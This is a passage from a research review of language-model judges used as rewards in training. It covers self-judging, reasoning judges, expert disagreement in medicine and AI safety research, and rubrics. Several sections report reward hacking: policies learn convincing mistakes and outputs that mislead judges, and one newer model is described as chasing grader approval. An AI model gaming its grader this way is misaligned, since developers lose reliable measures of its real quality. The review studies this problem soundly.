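Self-judging can work at first and fail only later in training. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, had the base version of Qwen3 4B solve GSM8K problems and then answer the question "Is the answer correct?" about its own solutions. The reward was the log probability it gave to "Yes". Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly as it did when they rewarded correct answers. Accuracy collapsed only when they continued training well past that point, while the reward kept rising.

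The early success probably depended on what the policy could already do. It could write out its reasoning, and a base model that improves from 30% to 90% so quickly must have had most of the skill before training. It could therefore raise its reward easily by solving the problem. Zhou's policy had no room to reason, and Wang's smaller one could barely improve even when rewarded for correct answers, so their main way to raise the reward was to produce more convincing mistakes.

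Rentschler and Roberts added three other models as judges and averaged the rewards. The reward became smoother, but accuracy collapsed in the same way, which fits the evidence that judges from different families share many of their mistakes. Showing the judge the correct answers to some of the training problems prevented the collapse. Accuracy remained stable with answers to 10% of the problems and declined only slightly with 1%.

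The form of the reward may explain why so few correct answers were enough. Rentschler and Roberts compared each solution's reward with the average for the same problem and did not rescale the differences. Suppose the policy has learned to convince the judge so well that the judge gives "Yes" a probability of 0.98 or 0.99 whatever the solution. The rewards then differ by only ln(0.99 / 0.98), or about 0.01. On a problem where the judge can see the correct answer, it might give 0.99 to a right solution and 0.01 to a wrong one, a difference of 4.6. One such problem would outweigh more than 400 of the others. If this is the reason, the method might need more correct answers under standard GRPO, which rescales the differences for each problem and so removes most of this extra weight.

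### Reasoning judges and a gold measure that can fail

These studies of mathematics used an answer key as the gold measure. For open-ended requests, researchers usually have to use a stronger model instead. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. That model scored about 164,000 answers, and the researchers trained Qwen3 judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to predict the scores. They then used the judges to train three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

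Every policy trained by a judge that scored answers without reasoning eventually exploited the judge's mistakes. Larger judges delayed this and led to a higher peak gold score, but even a 14-billion-parameter judge did not prevent it for a 4-billion-parameter policy. Adding a drift penalty didn't prevent it either. When the judges were reasoning models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the policies' gold scores kept rising until the end of training.

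The judges' agreement with the gold measure was a poor predictor of which judge would do better. The table shows agreement on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance.

| Judge | Agreement with the gold measure | Policies' gold scores in long training |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14 billion, no reasoning, with criteria written by the gold measure | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
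| 4 billion, learned to reason from its own attempts | 85.1 | Rose, then fell |
| 4 billion, first copied the gold measure's reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |

The last two judges had the same number of parameters and almost the same agreement, but only one had learned from the gold measure's written reasoning. Liu and colleagues conclude that this access was essential. The reasoning also had to be detailed, since judges that copied shorter reasoning, averaging about 40 or 200 tokens instead of nearly 1,000, generally produced weaker policies.

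However, some of the gains came from outputs that mislead judges, including the gold measure. Because the judge and the gold measure could make the same mistakes, exploiting the judge's mistakes also raised the gold score. The highest scores in the table are therefore not evidence that people would prefer the answers.

The same problem may explain why Liu and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Raychev and colleagues, whose policies usually did better under judges that answered immediately. In Liu and colleagues' study, as in the story-writing experiments, the judges that came out ahead worked the same way as the gold measure, which reasons before it scores an answer. A judge that closely imitates the gold measure may share more of its mistakes, so the gold measure would not detect when the policy exploits them. Human ratings of the finished policies could show how much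 of each result is real, but neither study collected them.

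## How far general-purpose judges depart from domain experts

Much specialist work has no answer key, so developers have to use practitioners' opinions as the standard. Random errors harm training much less than repeated ones, so why a general-purpose judge disagrees with practitioners matters as much as how often it does.

### Facts, priorities and unwritten judgement

A judge may lack a fact it needs to compare two answers. Suppose a man with a milk allergy asks which coffee creamers he can use, and gets two confident-sounding answers. One is to use anything labelled "non-dairy". The other is to check the ingredients for casein, a milk protein that American "non-dairy" creamers can contain. A judge without this information about casein can only compare the answers' style.

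A judge may also know the facts but weigh them wrongly. Suppose a woman who takes insulin for diabetes asks about starting a ketogenic diet, which is very low in carbohydrates. One answer sets out a week of meals and mentions in its last line that she may need less insulin. Another gives no meals but opens by telling her to see her doctor first, because cutting carbohydrates on her usual dose could make her blood sugar dangerously low. Both answers are accurate. A judge might prefer the first because it is more complete, while a dietitian would probably prefer the second because professional standards put the safety warning before the meal plan.

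Some expertise is harder to state as a rule. Suppose two research proposals, both clear and feasible, ask how to predict attacks that a safety test left out. One would classify attacks from published papers, and the other would measure whether a model learns anything useful to an attacker from running inside the monitored system. An experienced researcher may expect the first to produce a list that nobody uses, and may usually be right in such judgements, but have no rule for choosing the better proposal in the next pair. If the researcher can explain the choice, someone can write the explanation down as a criterion, so the boundary between a professional standard and unwritten judgement isn't fixed.

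### Dietitians, psychologists and GPT-4

In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) made an early comparison of GPT-4's judgments with those of ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists. They wrote 25 prompts for each field, on subjects such as food allergies, managing a disease, anxiety and depression. GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 answered every prompt. For each pair of answers, the experts and GPT-4 chose the better one, answered two narrower questions, such as which was more accurate, and explained their choices. In a second version of the test, the prompt told GPT-4 to act as an expert dietitian or psychologist.

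The table shows how often GPT-4 agreed with the experts.

| Question | Dietetics, plain prompt | Dietetics, expert prompt | Mental health, plain prompt | Mental health, expert prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which answer is better overall? | 64% | 68% | 60% | 64% |
| Accuracy | 56% | 67% | 80% | 80% |
| Clarity | 55% | 60% | 70% | 40% |
| Professional standards | 80% | 80% | 64% | 73% |
| Educational context | 55% | 45% | 60% | 70% |
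| Personalisation | 56% | 44% | 67% | 67% |

The experts agreed with one another on the better answer 75% of the time in dietetics and 72% in mental health. Chance agreement is 50%, so in dietetics GPT-4 got 28% of the way from chance to perfect agreement and the experts got 50%. Both figures may be too high, because a rater who simply preferred the stronger of the two models that wrote the answers would agree with others more than half the time.

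The test was too small to support detailed conclusions. Each field had 50 narrower questions, two for each of 25 prompts, or about ten for each table row after the first. The drop in agreement on clarity from 70% to 40% therefore comes from about three questions. The overall figures are all multiples of four percentage points, as they would be if the researchers compared GPT-4 with a single combined verdict on each prompt. In that case, telling GPT-4 to act as an expert raised agreement by one prompt out of 25 in each field. The study's abstract reports only the slightly higher figures obtained with that instruction, 68% and 64%.

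In their written explanations, the experts identified problems that GPT-4 often missed. One dietitian objected to an answer about diabetes because it failed to communicate the dangers of a ketogenic diet. Another marked down a misleading claim about carbohydrates and disease risk. A psychologist called one answer "harmful, bad" because it told the user what disorder they probably had based on a couple of vague symptoms. GPT-4's explanations often repeated details from the answers instead of addressing such problems. GPT-4 also tended to rate longer, more detailed answers as clearer. The experts sometimes wanted detail too, but they worried that too much would confuse a client, or alarm one with obsessive-compulsive disorder.

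Most of these failures seem to reflect poor prioritisation more than missing knowledge. GPT-4 could very likely have explained, if asked, why nobody should diagnose a disorder from two vague symptoms. Similarly, Yue and Vance found that a judge could often answer the trivia questions on which it had rejected correct replies. Still, GPT-4 explained its choices only afterwards, in two or three sentences, so the absence of an objection is weak evidence about what affected its choice. It did agree with the experts on some points, generally favouring answers that referred people to a professional and sometimes rewarding an encouraging tone.

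### Whose preferences the judge shares

Szymanski and colleagues then gave the same pairs to ten ordinary readers per field, recruited online. GPT-4 agreed with them 80% of the time in both fields, well above its agreement with the experts. Telling GPT-4 to act as an expert lowered that agreement to 76%. One changed verdict per field could account for both this drop and the rise in agreement with experts.

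The researchers report a highly significant difference between lay readers and experts (p < 0.0001). But if each prompt had only one combined verdict, the lay readers sided with GPT-4 on nine more of the 50 prompts than the experts did, which gives a p-value of only about 0.05. I expect the direction of the difference to hold up, but its size is uncertain.

Their explanation, which they didn't test, is that developers tune language models mostly on the preferences of people without specialist training, so the models learn those preferences. GPT-4 and the lay readers might also have agreed because neither could spot the clinical problems, so both judged on detail and polish. Judges don't always side with lay readers. In Narayanan's test on news summaries, a 32-billion-parameter judge agreed moderately with experts and hardly at all with crowdworkers. But recognising a good news summary takes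 no clinical training, so there were fewer problems that the judge could miss for lack of expertise.

### Judges in healthcare since 2024

Language models have improved since GPT-4, but researchers' methods for checking them as judges in medicine have not improved as fast. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) screened 11,727 papers and found 49 studies that used a language model to judge medical text. In 43 of them, the judge had no medical specialisation, even though the review set a low bar and counted a prompt telling the model to act as an expert.

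Thirteen studies involved no human evaluators, and 21 had between one and four. Only five had 20 or more, among them HealthBench, to which 262 physicians contributed, and MedHELM, a collection of medical tests with 49 clinicians from 14 specialties. Thirty-six studies did not test for bias, and no study tested whether a judge's verdicts stayed the same over time, although both clinical guidelines and the commercial models used as judges change.

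Agreement with clinicians was highest for structured documentation, at 0.82 to 0.93, and lowest for complex reasoning, at 0.47 to 0.71. Those ranges combine different statistics, so they support only a rough order. The order makes sense because a judge can check a clinical summary mostly by reading it carefully against the patient's record, but to assess a diagnosis it has to know what the answer left out.

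In 27 of the 49 studies, every judge came from OpenAI's GPT family. Li and colleagues warn that when a model from the same family also wrote the answers, both may lack the same medical knowledge, so the judge will give a wrong answer a high score. They add that researchers cannot use measures of agreement to distinguish accurate judging from shared ignorance. That is true when the measures compare one model's verdicts with another's, but a clinician who knows the missing fact would catch the error, so the thirteen studies without human evaluators are the hardest to trust.

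In law, Huang, Zhou and colleagues' benchmark probably understates the gap between general-purpose judges and lawyers, because of how they filtered its pairs.

### Ninety-two pairs of research proposals

Clinical answers mix all three kinds of expertise, but research proposals depend more on the unwritten kind, because the reader has to predict which experiments will be worth running. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could predict the preferences of AI safety researchers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions about problems in the field. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers scoring each one. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

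Before the discussions, two researchers preferred the same proposal in a pair only 53% of the time. Baig and colleagues therefore kept only the pairs where one researcher reported strong confidence after discussion and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. They also limited how often any proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs, and they estimate that other researchers would agree with the labels on 77% of them.

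Nineteen models, reasoning at maximum effort, scored between about 41% and 60%, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scoring highest. A model that guesses on 92 pairs will score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, so Fable 5 was at the edge of the range expected from guessing and the other 18 were inside it. With that many models, one could well have reached 60% by guessing. But pure luck is less likely because Fable 5's score rose with longer reasoning, from 48% to 60% on this test and from 46% to 58% on a version where it scored one proposal at a time.

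Part of the gap arose because the models judged proposals by how well they answered their question. The models and the researchers had the same scoring guide, which said not to focus on this. When both proposals answered the same question, 42% of the models' justifications were based on fit to that question, compared with 5% when the questions differed. Hiding the question raised the models' accuracy by 17 points on the 18 same-question pairs, or about three pairs. On the 74 pairs with different questions, Fable 5 chose the researchers' favourite 69% of the time, much closer to the human estimate.

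Examples of the researchers' earlier choices raised the accuracy of some models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, but not of others, such as Claude Opus 5. The models' justifications suggest this is because they often relied on shortcuts that do little to explain why one proposal is better than another, such as noticing which techniques a particular researcher tended to like.

The way the proposals were filtered may also make the test harder for models than ordinary use. Opus 4.6 graded candidate proposals and discarded the ones it rated lower before any researcher saw them. If the other models' ratings agree with its own, as those of models from different companies often do, this step removed many of the differences they would have detected. Much the same happens in AI-feedback training. As a policy's answers come to score better with its judge, more of the remaining differences between them are ones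 the judge doesn't detect.

Sarah Wang reran the test on newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (November 2026). Two scored near chance, and Astra scored somewhat below 50%. With so few pairs, Astra's score may be bad luck, but it is certainly not an improvement on Fable 5. The result fits Mowshowitz's description of Astra, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), as a model that solves extremely hard problems, struggles to work out what a user wanted, and is very good at pursuing whatever an AI grader will rate highly.

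### Strong researchers that judge poorly

Claude Opus 4.8 scored no better than chance on the TASTE pairs, but it did well at research when it could test its ideas. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents built on Opus 4.8 looked for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and sycophancy. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained a model for about half an hour, checked the result on public benchmarks, and then tried to improve the method. Twenty-eight experienced researchers had up to eight hours to develop methods for the same benchmarks, and the agents' best methods beat theirs.

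Newer models have done well at choosing experiments too. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended problems in AI research and had a separate coding agent run the experiments they designed. The best human expert needed 2.3 times as much computation on experiments as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same score, although the uncertainty is wide (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37).

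Two tests of how well models produce research give only indirect evidence of where they may struggle to judge it. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared proposals that models wrote from the literature available in 2025 with the work that researchers published in 2026. The proposals matched the broad directions of that work but fell far behind on concrete approaches.

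The successes seem to differ from the failures in whether the model receives the results of its choices. Opus 4.8 could propose a poor method, get a benchmark score and try something else. A judge in AI-feedback training normally chooses between two answers and receives no later signal that it chose badly. General capability may therefore help a policy much more than it helps the judge of an open-ended task. If so, a model's record in mathematics or coding would be a poor guide to how well it can grade specialist work.

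A model that disagrees with researchers about which proposal is better might sometimes be right, so the missing 40% is not necessarily all error. TASTE measures agreement with ten researchers, and nobody ran the proposals to see whether the ones they preferred led to better research. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, giving the agents human ideas to start from made no difference to their results. I don't think expert error explains the near-chance scores, since the labels come from cases where experts felt sure and others mostly agreed. This argument is also weaker in dietetics, where much of what an expert adds is knowledge of established risks.

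### When the experts disagree too

Defenders of general-purpose judges point out that no judge can agree perfectly with people who disagree among themselves. How much agreement is possible? Suppose that on every pair, a share q of experts prefers the more popular answer. Two experts chosen at random then agree with probability

a = q² + (1 − q)²,

because they either both choose the popular answer or both choose the other one. Solving for q gives

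q = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2.

The dietitians agreed with each other on 75% of pairs. If the same share of them prefers the popular answer on every pair, that share is about 85%, so a judge that always chose the popular answer would agree with a randomly chosen dietitian about 85% of the time. The maximum is lower if the dietitians are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on others. With half the pairs of each type, it falls to 75%, the same as the dietitians' agreement with each other. The highest agreement a judge could reach with a dietitian is therefore between 75% and 85%.

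GPT-4's 64% was well short of that range. More recent medical judges seem to be much closer to the limit. On HealthBench, Li and colleagues report macro F1 scores of 0.57 to 0.71 between models and physicians, and 0.57 to 0.73 between physicians. Macro F1 averages how well two graders match on "yes" verdicts and on "no" verdicts. On MedHELM, the correlation between a panel of model judges and the clinicians was 0.47, slightly higher than the 0.43 among the clinicians. This is possible because, as the formula shows, combining several verdicts can bring a panel closer to the typical clinician than another individual would be.

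These good results don't show that the judges have a physician's expertise. On HealthBench the judge checks answers against criteria that physicians supplied, so it doesn't have to work out for itself that a warning is missing. GPT-4 often failed to do that when Szymanski and colleagues simply asked it which answer was better.

The same score can be good or poor in TASTE, depending on how often the researchers agreed with each other. Their original preferences agreed 53% of the time, which by the formula puts the ceiling between 53% and 62%, so a model scoring 60% would be about as good as possible. On the final 92 pairs, agreement was 77% and the ceiling is between 77% and 87%, so 60% is a poor result. Filtering out the disagreements did not bring the models up to the experts' level, so disagreement among experts can't be the main reason for the models' low scores.

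A ceiling on agreement also doesn't show what kinds of mistakes judges make below it. Baig and colleagues recorded the researchers' discussions and had a language model classify the causes of disagreement. In 17% of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about earlier work. Another 21% came from differences in how they weighed importance, novelty and ease, and 23% from different expectations, such as whether a technique would work in new settings. Misreadings will mostly average out over a large dataset, but different expectations won't if everyone on the panel learned the field in the same place. That is a fair worry here, because the ten researchers were recruited from only two organisations. A single judge that consistently prefers detail can have the same agreement rate as a careless expert and do much more damage in training.

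### What expert labels would buy

This difference decides whether expert feedback is worth its price. Szymanski and colleagues paid each expert $75 for 25 pairs, or $3 a pair, although that included the narrower questions and the explanations. Lee and colleagues priced a GPT-4 label for a pair of summaries at about $0.06. When errors are random, the number of labels that training needs grows as 1/(1 − 2e)², where e is the error rate. Take the most popular verdict among the dietitians as correct. GPT-4's agreement of 64% then gives 1 − 2e = 0.28, and a single dietitian's agreement of 75% to 85% gives 0.50 to about 0.71. One dietitian's label is therefore worth between

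(0.50 / 0.28)² ≈ 3.2 and (0.71 / 0.28)² ≈ 6.4

labels from GPT-4. Six or seven of those cost about $0.40, so at these prices the developer should buy from GPT-4 and ignore the dietitians.

That conclusion holds only if the errors were random, and the experts' comments suggest that many were not. A policy trained on GPT-4's labels could learn to write long answers and diagnose people early, no matter how many labels the developer bought. In that case, a few hundred expert labels would be more useful for finding the pattern in the errors than for training the policy directly.

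Few training runs in healthcare can test this reasoning. Only three of the 49 studies that Li and colleagues reviewed used the judge to train a model, while 37 used it only to evaluate one. A direct test would train the same policy twice on the same patients' questions, once on clinicians' choices and once on a general-purpose judge's. Experiments that come close tend not to isolate that difference. Zhang and colleagues trained medical policies with several judges, but every judge used the same written criteria. Tao and Li compared a model's labels with human ones, but the human labels came from crowdworkers. The evidence that general-purpose feedback makes specialist policies worse is therefore mostly indirect. It comes from disagreements between judges and experts, and from other experiments on what happens to systematic errors during training.

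The clinicians who grade the finished policies in such a test should not be the ones who supplied the labels. A policy trained on ten dietitians' choices may partly learn their personal preferences, as the models in TASTE did when they picked up individual researchers' favourite techniques. If the same ten dietitians then graded its answers, the expert-trained policy would have an advantage from qualities that patients might never notice.

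## Supplying the knowledge a judge lacks

A developer who can't train a specialist judge can instead put the missing knowledge into the judge's prompt, such as a correct answer, the documents that settle the question, or an expert's list of criteria. Checking an answer against a text takes less expertise than knowing what the text contains, so a cheap judge with the right information might grade better than an expensive one without it.

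### A correct answer to compare with

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested this in finance. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers, spending about an hour on each. One was about how a two-year telephone lease would appear in a company's accounts. The researchers added 40 questions in mathematics and reasoning, collected answers from six models, and had annotators mark every answer right or wrong. Five of the models then acted as judges and chose between a right and a wrong answer to the same question. Because the annotators had also marked the judges' own answers, the researchers knew which questions each judge had answered correctly.

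The table shows agreement with the annotators for four of the judges, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Judge | Questions it could answer: no reference | Expert's reference | Questions it got wrong: no reference | Its own answer as reference | Expert's reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4, 14 billion | 0.67 | 0.91 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
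| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |

The expert's reference raised GPT-4o from 0.30 to 0.83 on the questions it had got wrong, so most of the shortfall came from not knowing the answer, though those questions may also be harder to grade. Writing its own reference first helped GPT-4o grade questions it could answer (0.86, up from 0.78) but hurt its grading on the others. Committing to an answer before grading has the same limit.

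A reference answer made up for a large difference in strength between judges. Krumdick and colleagues report that Qwen2.5 7B with a reference can judge the same answers better than GPT-4o without one. They did equally well on the questions each could answer, and Qwen did much better on the questions each got wrong. When both had the reference, GPT-4o was better by 0.14 and 0.20, so the stronger judge still made better use of the same information. The annotators also had the references, which probably raised their agreement with judges that saw them, though the questions were written to have only one right answer.

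A wrong reference is worse than none. On the questions GPT-4o could answer, the judges' agreement was 0.69 when they had the expert's reference, 0.46 when they had no reference, and 0.21 when the researchers had edited the reference to reach a wrong conclusion. A reference taken from another question did no harm (0.50), so the danger is a reference that looks right. With the edited references, the judges mostly rejected correct answers, although they sometimes identified the mistake and went against the reference.

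References written by models are often wrong. MT-Bench comes with GPT-4's answers to its mathematics and reasoning questions, and Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 were wrong or badly reasoned. In training, references based on an outdated guideline would make the judge reject every up-to-date answer on that subject. Repeated rejections of that kind made Yue and Vance's policies stop answering questions about former states.

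Experts don't have to write every reference. GPT-4o's answers, used as references after people confirmed they were correct, gave an agreement of 0.61, close to the 0.69 for expert-written ones. This could save a good deal of work, since one expert spending an hour on each reference would need about ten working years to cover 20,000 medical questions.

A model that grades answers to legal questions can reject correct ones even when it has the official answers. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a model graded GPT-4o's answers to questions about statutes against the official answers and agreed with human raters on 88.3% of them. It accepted only about 3% of the wrong answers but rejected 15% of the right ones, often because they were accurate but not specific enough. The raters were two of the researchers, who didn't need specialist legal training because they had the relevant documents and, like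 the model, the official answers.

### When one good answer is not the only one

A reference is less useful when good answers can differ. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash check each sentence in summaries of news articles for errors. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of two rates: the share of wrong sentences the model flagged and the share of correct sentences it left alone. Guessing scores 50%.

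| What the judge saw besides the summary | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 56.5% |
| A correct summary written by a person | 55.2% |
| The article | 76.9% |
| The article and the correct summary | 61.8% |

Giving the judge a correct summary as well as the article undid most of the article's benefit. The judge flagged 70% of the correct sentences when it had both, compared with 31% when it had only the article. Kumar and colleagues think the judge treated anything missing from the summary as unsupported, even when the article supported it.

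On factual questions with one right answer, the reference answer helped more than the background text. The same judge reached 91.9% with the reference answer, 85.2% with the background text, and 64.5% with neither. The reference helped partly because a correct short answer repeats it almost word for word. A treatment plan or a contract clause is usually more like the summary, because several versions can be acceptable, and a judge given a single expert's version could penalise the others.

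### Giving the judge the documents

A judge can't detect some errors without the source. In one of Kumar and colleagues' examples, a user asked what it costs on average to add a second floor to a house. The system retrieved three passages and replied that they didn't contain the answer. A judge that saw only this reply found no error in three attempts. When it also saw the passages, it pointed out that one gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

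A more expensive judge didn't make up for a missing source. Kumar and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, whose prices differ by a factor of 10 to 17, on 1,100 claims that people had checked against documents. Without the documents, the three scored between 56.5% and 58.7%. With them, they scored between 77.5% and 79.5%, so the worst judge with the documents beat the best without them by almost 19 points. Much smaller models can do some of this checking. One system is built on a small model that only tests whether one statement follows from another. In answers based on retrieved text, it found 92.7% of the errors, against 91.5% for Gemini, and raised a quarter fewer false alarms. It failed on summaries, where it flagged 92% of the correct ones, apparently because they paraphrased the source.

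These judges were given the right document, but a judge that does its own search may find the wrong one. When Kumar and colleagues substituted the source for a different question, false complaints rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer, compared with 7.5 with the true source. Mixing the true source with ten irrelevant documents did much less damage, and lowered the share of errors found by at most five points. A search that returns the right document among many irrelevant ones therefore seems safer than one that returns a single wrong document.

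The judge also needed very little of the source. Given only the three sentences closest to each claim, which made up 11% of the text, it found 98% as many errors as it did with the full text, but made slightly more false complaints. Requiring it to cite a numbered sentence for every complaint reduced false complaints from 3.36 to 2.88 per answer. Long documents were harder for the judge. On one set of long summaries, the source raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 70.0%, and having the judge restate the document first lowered it to 66.5%.

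A judge may have the information it needs and still be unable to check an answer. Kumar and colleagues had a model revise its own solutions to arithmetic word problems using a judge's criticisms. The judge could see the problem, but only about 20% of its criticisms were right, and the revisions left slightly fewer correct solutions than before. Reports based on an answer key increased the number of correct solutions. On a test of following explicit instructions, models initially met 84% of the requirements. After revision, they met 70% with feedback from a judge that couldn't see the instructions and about 88% with feedback from one that could. Telling the models to revise without feedback gave 87%, while giving them a program's list of failed requirements gave 90%. These were single revisions, not training runs, but they suggest letting a program do whatever grading it can.

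### Criteria for each question

A rubric can allow for different good answers, because it lists what an answer should contain without fixing the rest. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turned such lists into a training reward. In one version the judge checks each criterion separately, and the reward is

r = Σ w_j · c_j / Σ w_j,

where c_j is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't, and w_j is the weight of that criterion. In another version, the judge reads all the criteria and gives one rating from 1 to 10. That version did better overall, perhaps because it doesn't depend on weights that somebody chose by hand.

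They trained Qwen2.5 7B on about 3,500 questions from HealthBench, the medical test whose criteria physicians wrote, and tested it on another 1,000.

| What the judge saw besides the question and the answer | Policy's score on HealthBench |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric from a model that had not seen the reference | 32.0% |
| A rubric from a model that had seen the reference | 35.9% |
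| The physicians' own rubric | 34.8% |

This is some of the most direct evidence that supplying knowledge to a judge improves the policy it trains. It also worked better than fine-tuning on expert answers, which reached only 20.4%. The size of the gain is less certain, because HealthBench scores answers with a rubric, which favors policies trained on rubrics, and because GPT-4o-mini both judged during training and graded the results. A separate science test avoided that problem by using multiple-choice questions, and the best rubric method beat plain ratings by up to 7% in relative terms.

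Gunjal and colleagues also repeated the medical training with four judges.

| Judge | Policy's score with rubrics | Without rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.9% | 25.3% |
| Qwen, 32 billion parameters | 26.2% | 25.4% |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 25.0% | 24.9% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 26.7% | 22.0% |

They conclude that rubrics make training depend less on the size of the judge. With a rubric, the smallest judge trained a better policy than any judge without one. But the gap between the best and worst judges shrank only from 3.4 to 2.9 points, and the 14-billion-parameter judge gained almost nothing, so the narrowing depends on one model. Zhang and colleagues' medical experiments support the claim better, because a 1.5-billion-parameter self-judge with the same criteria came close to a judge twenty times its size.

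Structured criteria can also make small judges worse. In *LLMs as Judges for Domain-Specific Text*, presented at NeurIPS 2025, Benzine, Sengupta and colleagues had judges compare generated lines of oil-drilling reports with reference lines. One prompt asked only for a score, while others listed eight weighted criteria, with half the weight on whether the main operation matched. Large judges agreed more closely with human experts when given the criteria, but only models with 70 billion parameters or more handled the technical constraints well. Small models applied the weights wrongly, and the structure carried their mistakes into the score. A judge that misreads the main operation gets half the score wrong, whereas the error might have mattered less in a score based on an overall impression.

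The difference is probably in how much the judge must already know. A medical criterion in Gunjal and colleagues' data states the fact to look for, such as a dose, and under their instructions for writing criteria, a non-expert should be able to check each one. For the drilling criteria, the judge must decide whether two operations match in meaning, and the lines are in field shorthand such as "rih" for "run in hole". That takes drilling expertise, which the rubric organises but doesn't supply.

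Applying a medical rubric isn't always simple reading either. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), two groups of physicians, one of 90 and one of 45, each made 82,500 decisions about whether models' answers met set criteria. Agreement between the groups was low in 5% to 7% of cases for the three models on which they agreed most, but in more than 28% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5. On HealthBench, models agree with physicians about as often as physicians agree with one another, according to the review by Li, Akhtar and colleagues, but agreement among physicians is well short of perfect.

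### Who writes the criteria

Rubrics would take far less work to produce if the judge could write its own. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 1,147 hard pairs of answers and criteria written by experts. Many of the pairs were chosen because their surface features mislead a judge. *Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) used this benchmark to compare criteria from several sources.

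| Judge | Source of the criteria | Accuracy overall | On safety questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | None | 61.1% | 56.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | Wrote its own | 60.3% | 51.2% |
| GPT-OSS, 120 billion parameters | None | 55.2% | 60.0% |
| GPT-OSS, 120 billion | Wrote its own | 59.0% | 48.8% |
| GPT-OSS, 120 billion | People | 83.1% | 92.5% |
| GPT-OSS, 120 billion | Learned from preferences | 82.8% | 83.8% |

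With criteria written by people, the weaker judge beat GPT-5.4 by 22 points. GPT-5.4 gained nothing from writing its own criteria. Sun and colleagues argue that a model asked for criteria lists general qualities of good answers, such as clarity and completeness, which both answers in a close pair may have. A useful criterion names what one of them lacks. Some of the gap could also arise because the people who wrote the criteria shared the standards used to assign the labels.

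The method in the last row learns criteria from pairs that people have already compared. A model reads a pair, proposes criteria that tell the better answer from the worse, and adds them to a shared bank. Training then learns a weight for each criterion and a way to select a few that suit the prompt. After each round, the model studies the pairs it still gets wrong or only barely right, and proposes more. The judge finally compares answers A and B by the sign of

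F = Σ α_i · w_i · Δ_i,

where α_i measures how well criterion i suits the prompt and w_i is its learned weight. Δ_i runs from −1.25 to 1.25. It gets 1 point if only A meets the criterion and 0.25 if A is the better of the two on it, with the signs reversed when B has the advantage. Suppose A alone includes a safety warning, and both answers are well organised but B slightly more so. If α_i · w_i is 0.5 for the warning and 0.4 for organisation, F = 0.5 × 1.25 − 0.4 × 0.25 ≈ 0.53, and A wins.

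This removes the need for a new rubric on every question, but the knowledge still comes from people. Sun and colleagues learned their criteria from about 36,600 pairs covering general questions, code, languages and science. A hospital would need pairs that clinicians had compared, or the bank would contain only what ordinary raters notice. The learned criteria fell furthest behind people's criteria on safety questions. Sun and colleagues say that people still capture rare, high-stakes distinctions better there.

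Gunjal and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. They had models from Qwen 7B to GPT-4o write medical rubrics without seeing a reference answer, and policies trained with those rubrics scored between 31.1% and 34.2%. Showing o3-mini the reference answer raised the score by 3.5 points, slightly more than the gap between the best and worst of these writers. Model-written criteria about common pitfalls did not improve the score. The researchers suggest that anticipating mistakes takes clinical experience.

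In clinical work, model-written rubrics have come closer to matching clinicians' judgement, but partly because clinicians agreed less with one another. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) compared clinicians' rankings of medical notes with rankings based on rubrics written by OpenAI's o3, using a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. In early experiments, clinicians agreed with one another at 0.47 to 0.57 and with the rubrics at 0.34 to 0.44. In later experiments, where the notes were better and more alike, agreement with the rubrics rose to 0.42 to 0.46, while agreement among clinicians fell to 0.38 to 0.43. Models can also borrow criteria from similar questions. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that this worked better than fine-tuning a model to write rubrics, but scores from all its model-written rubrics correlated only moderately with scores from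 human-written ones, at 0.33 to 0.55.

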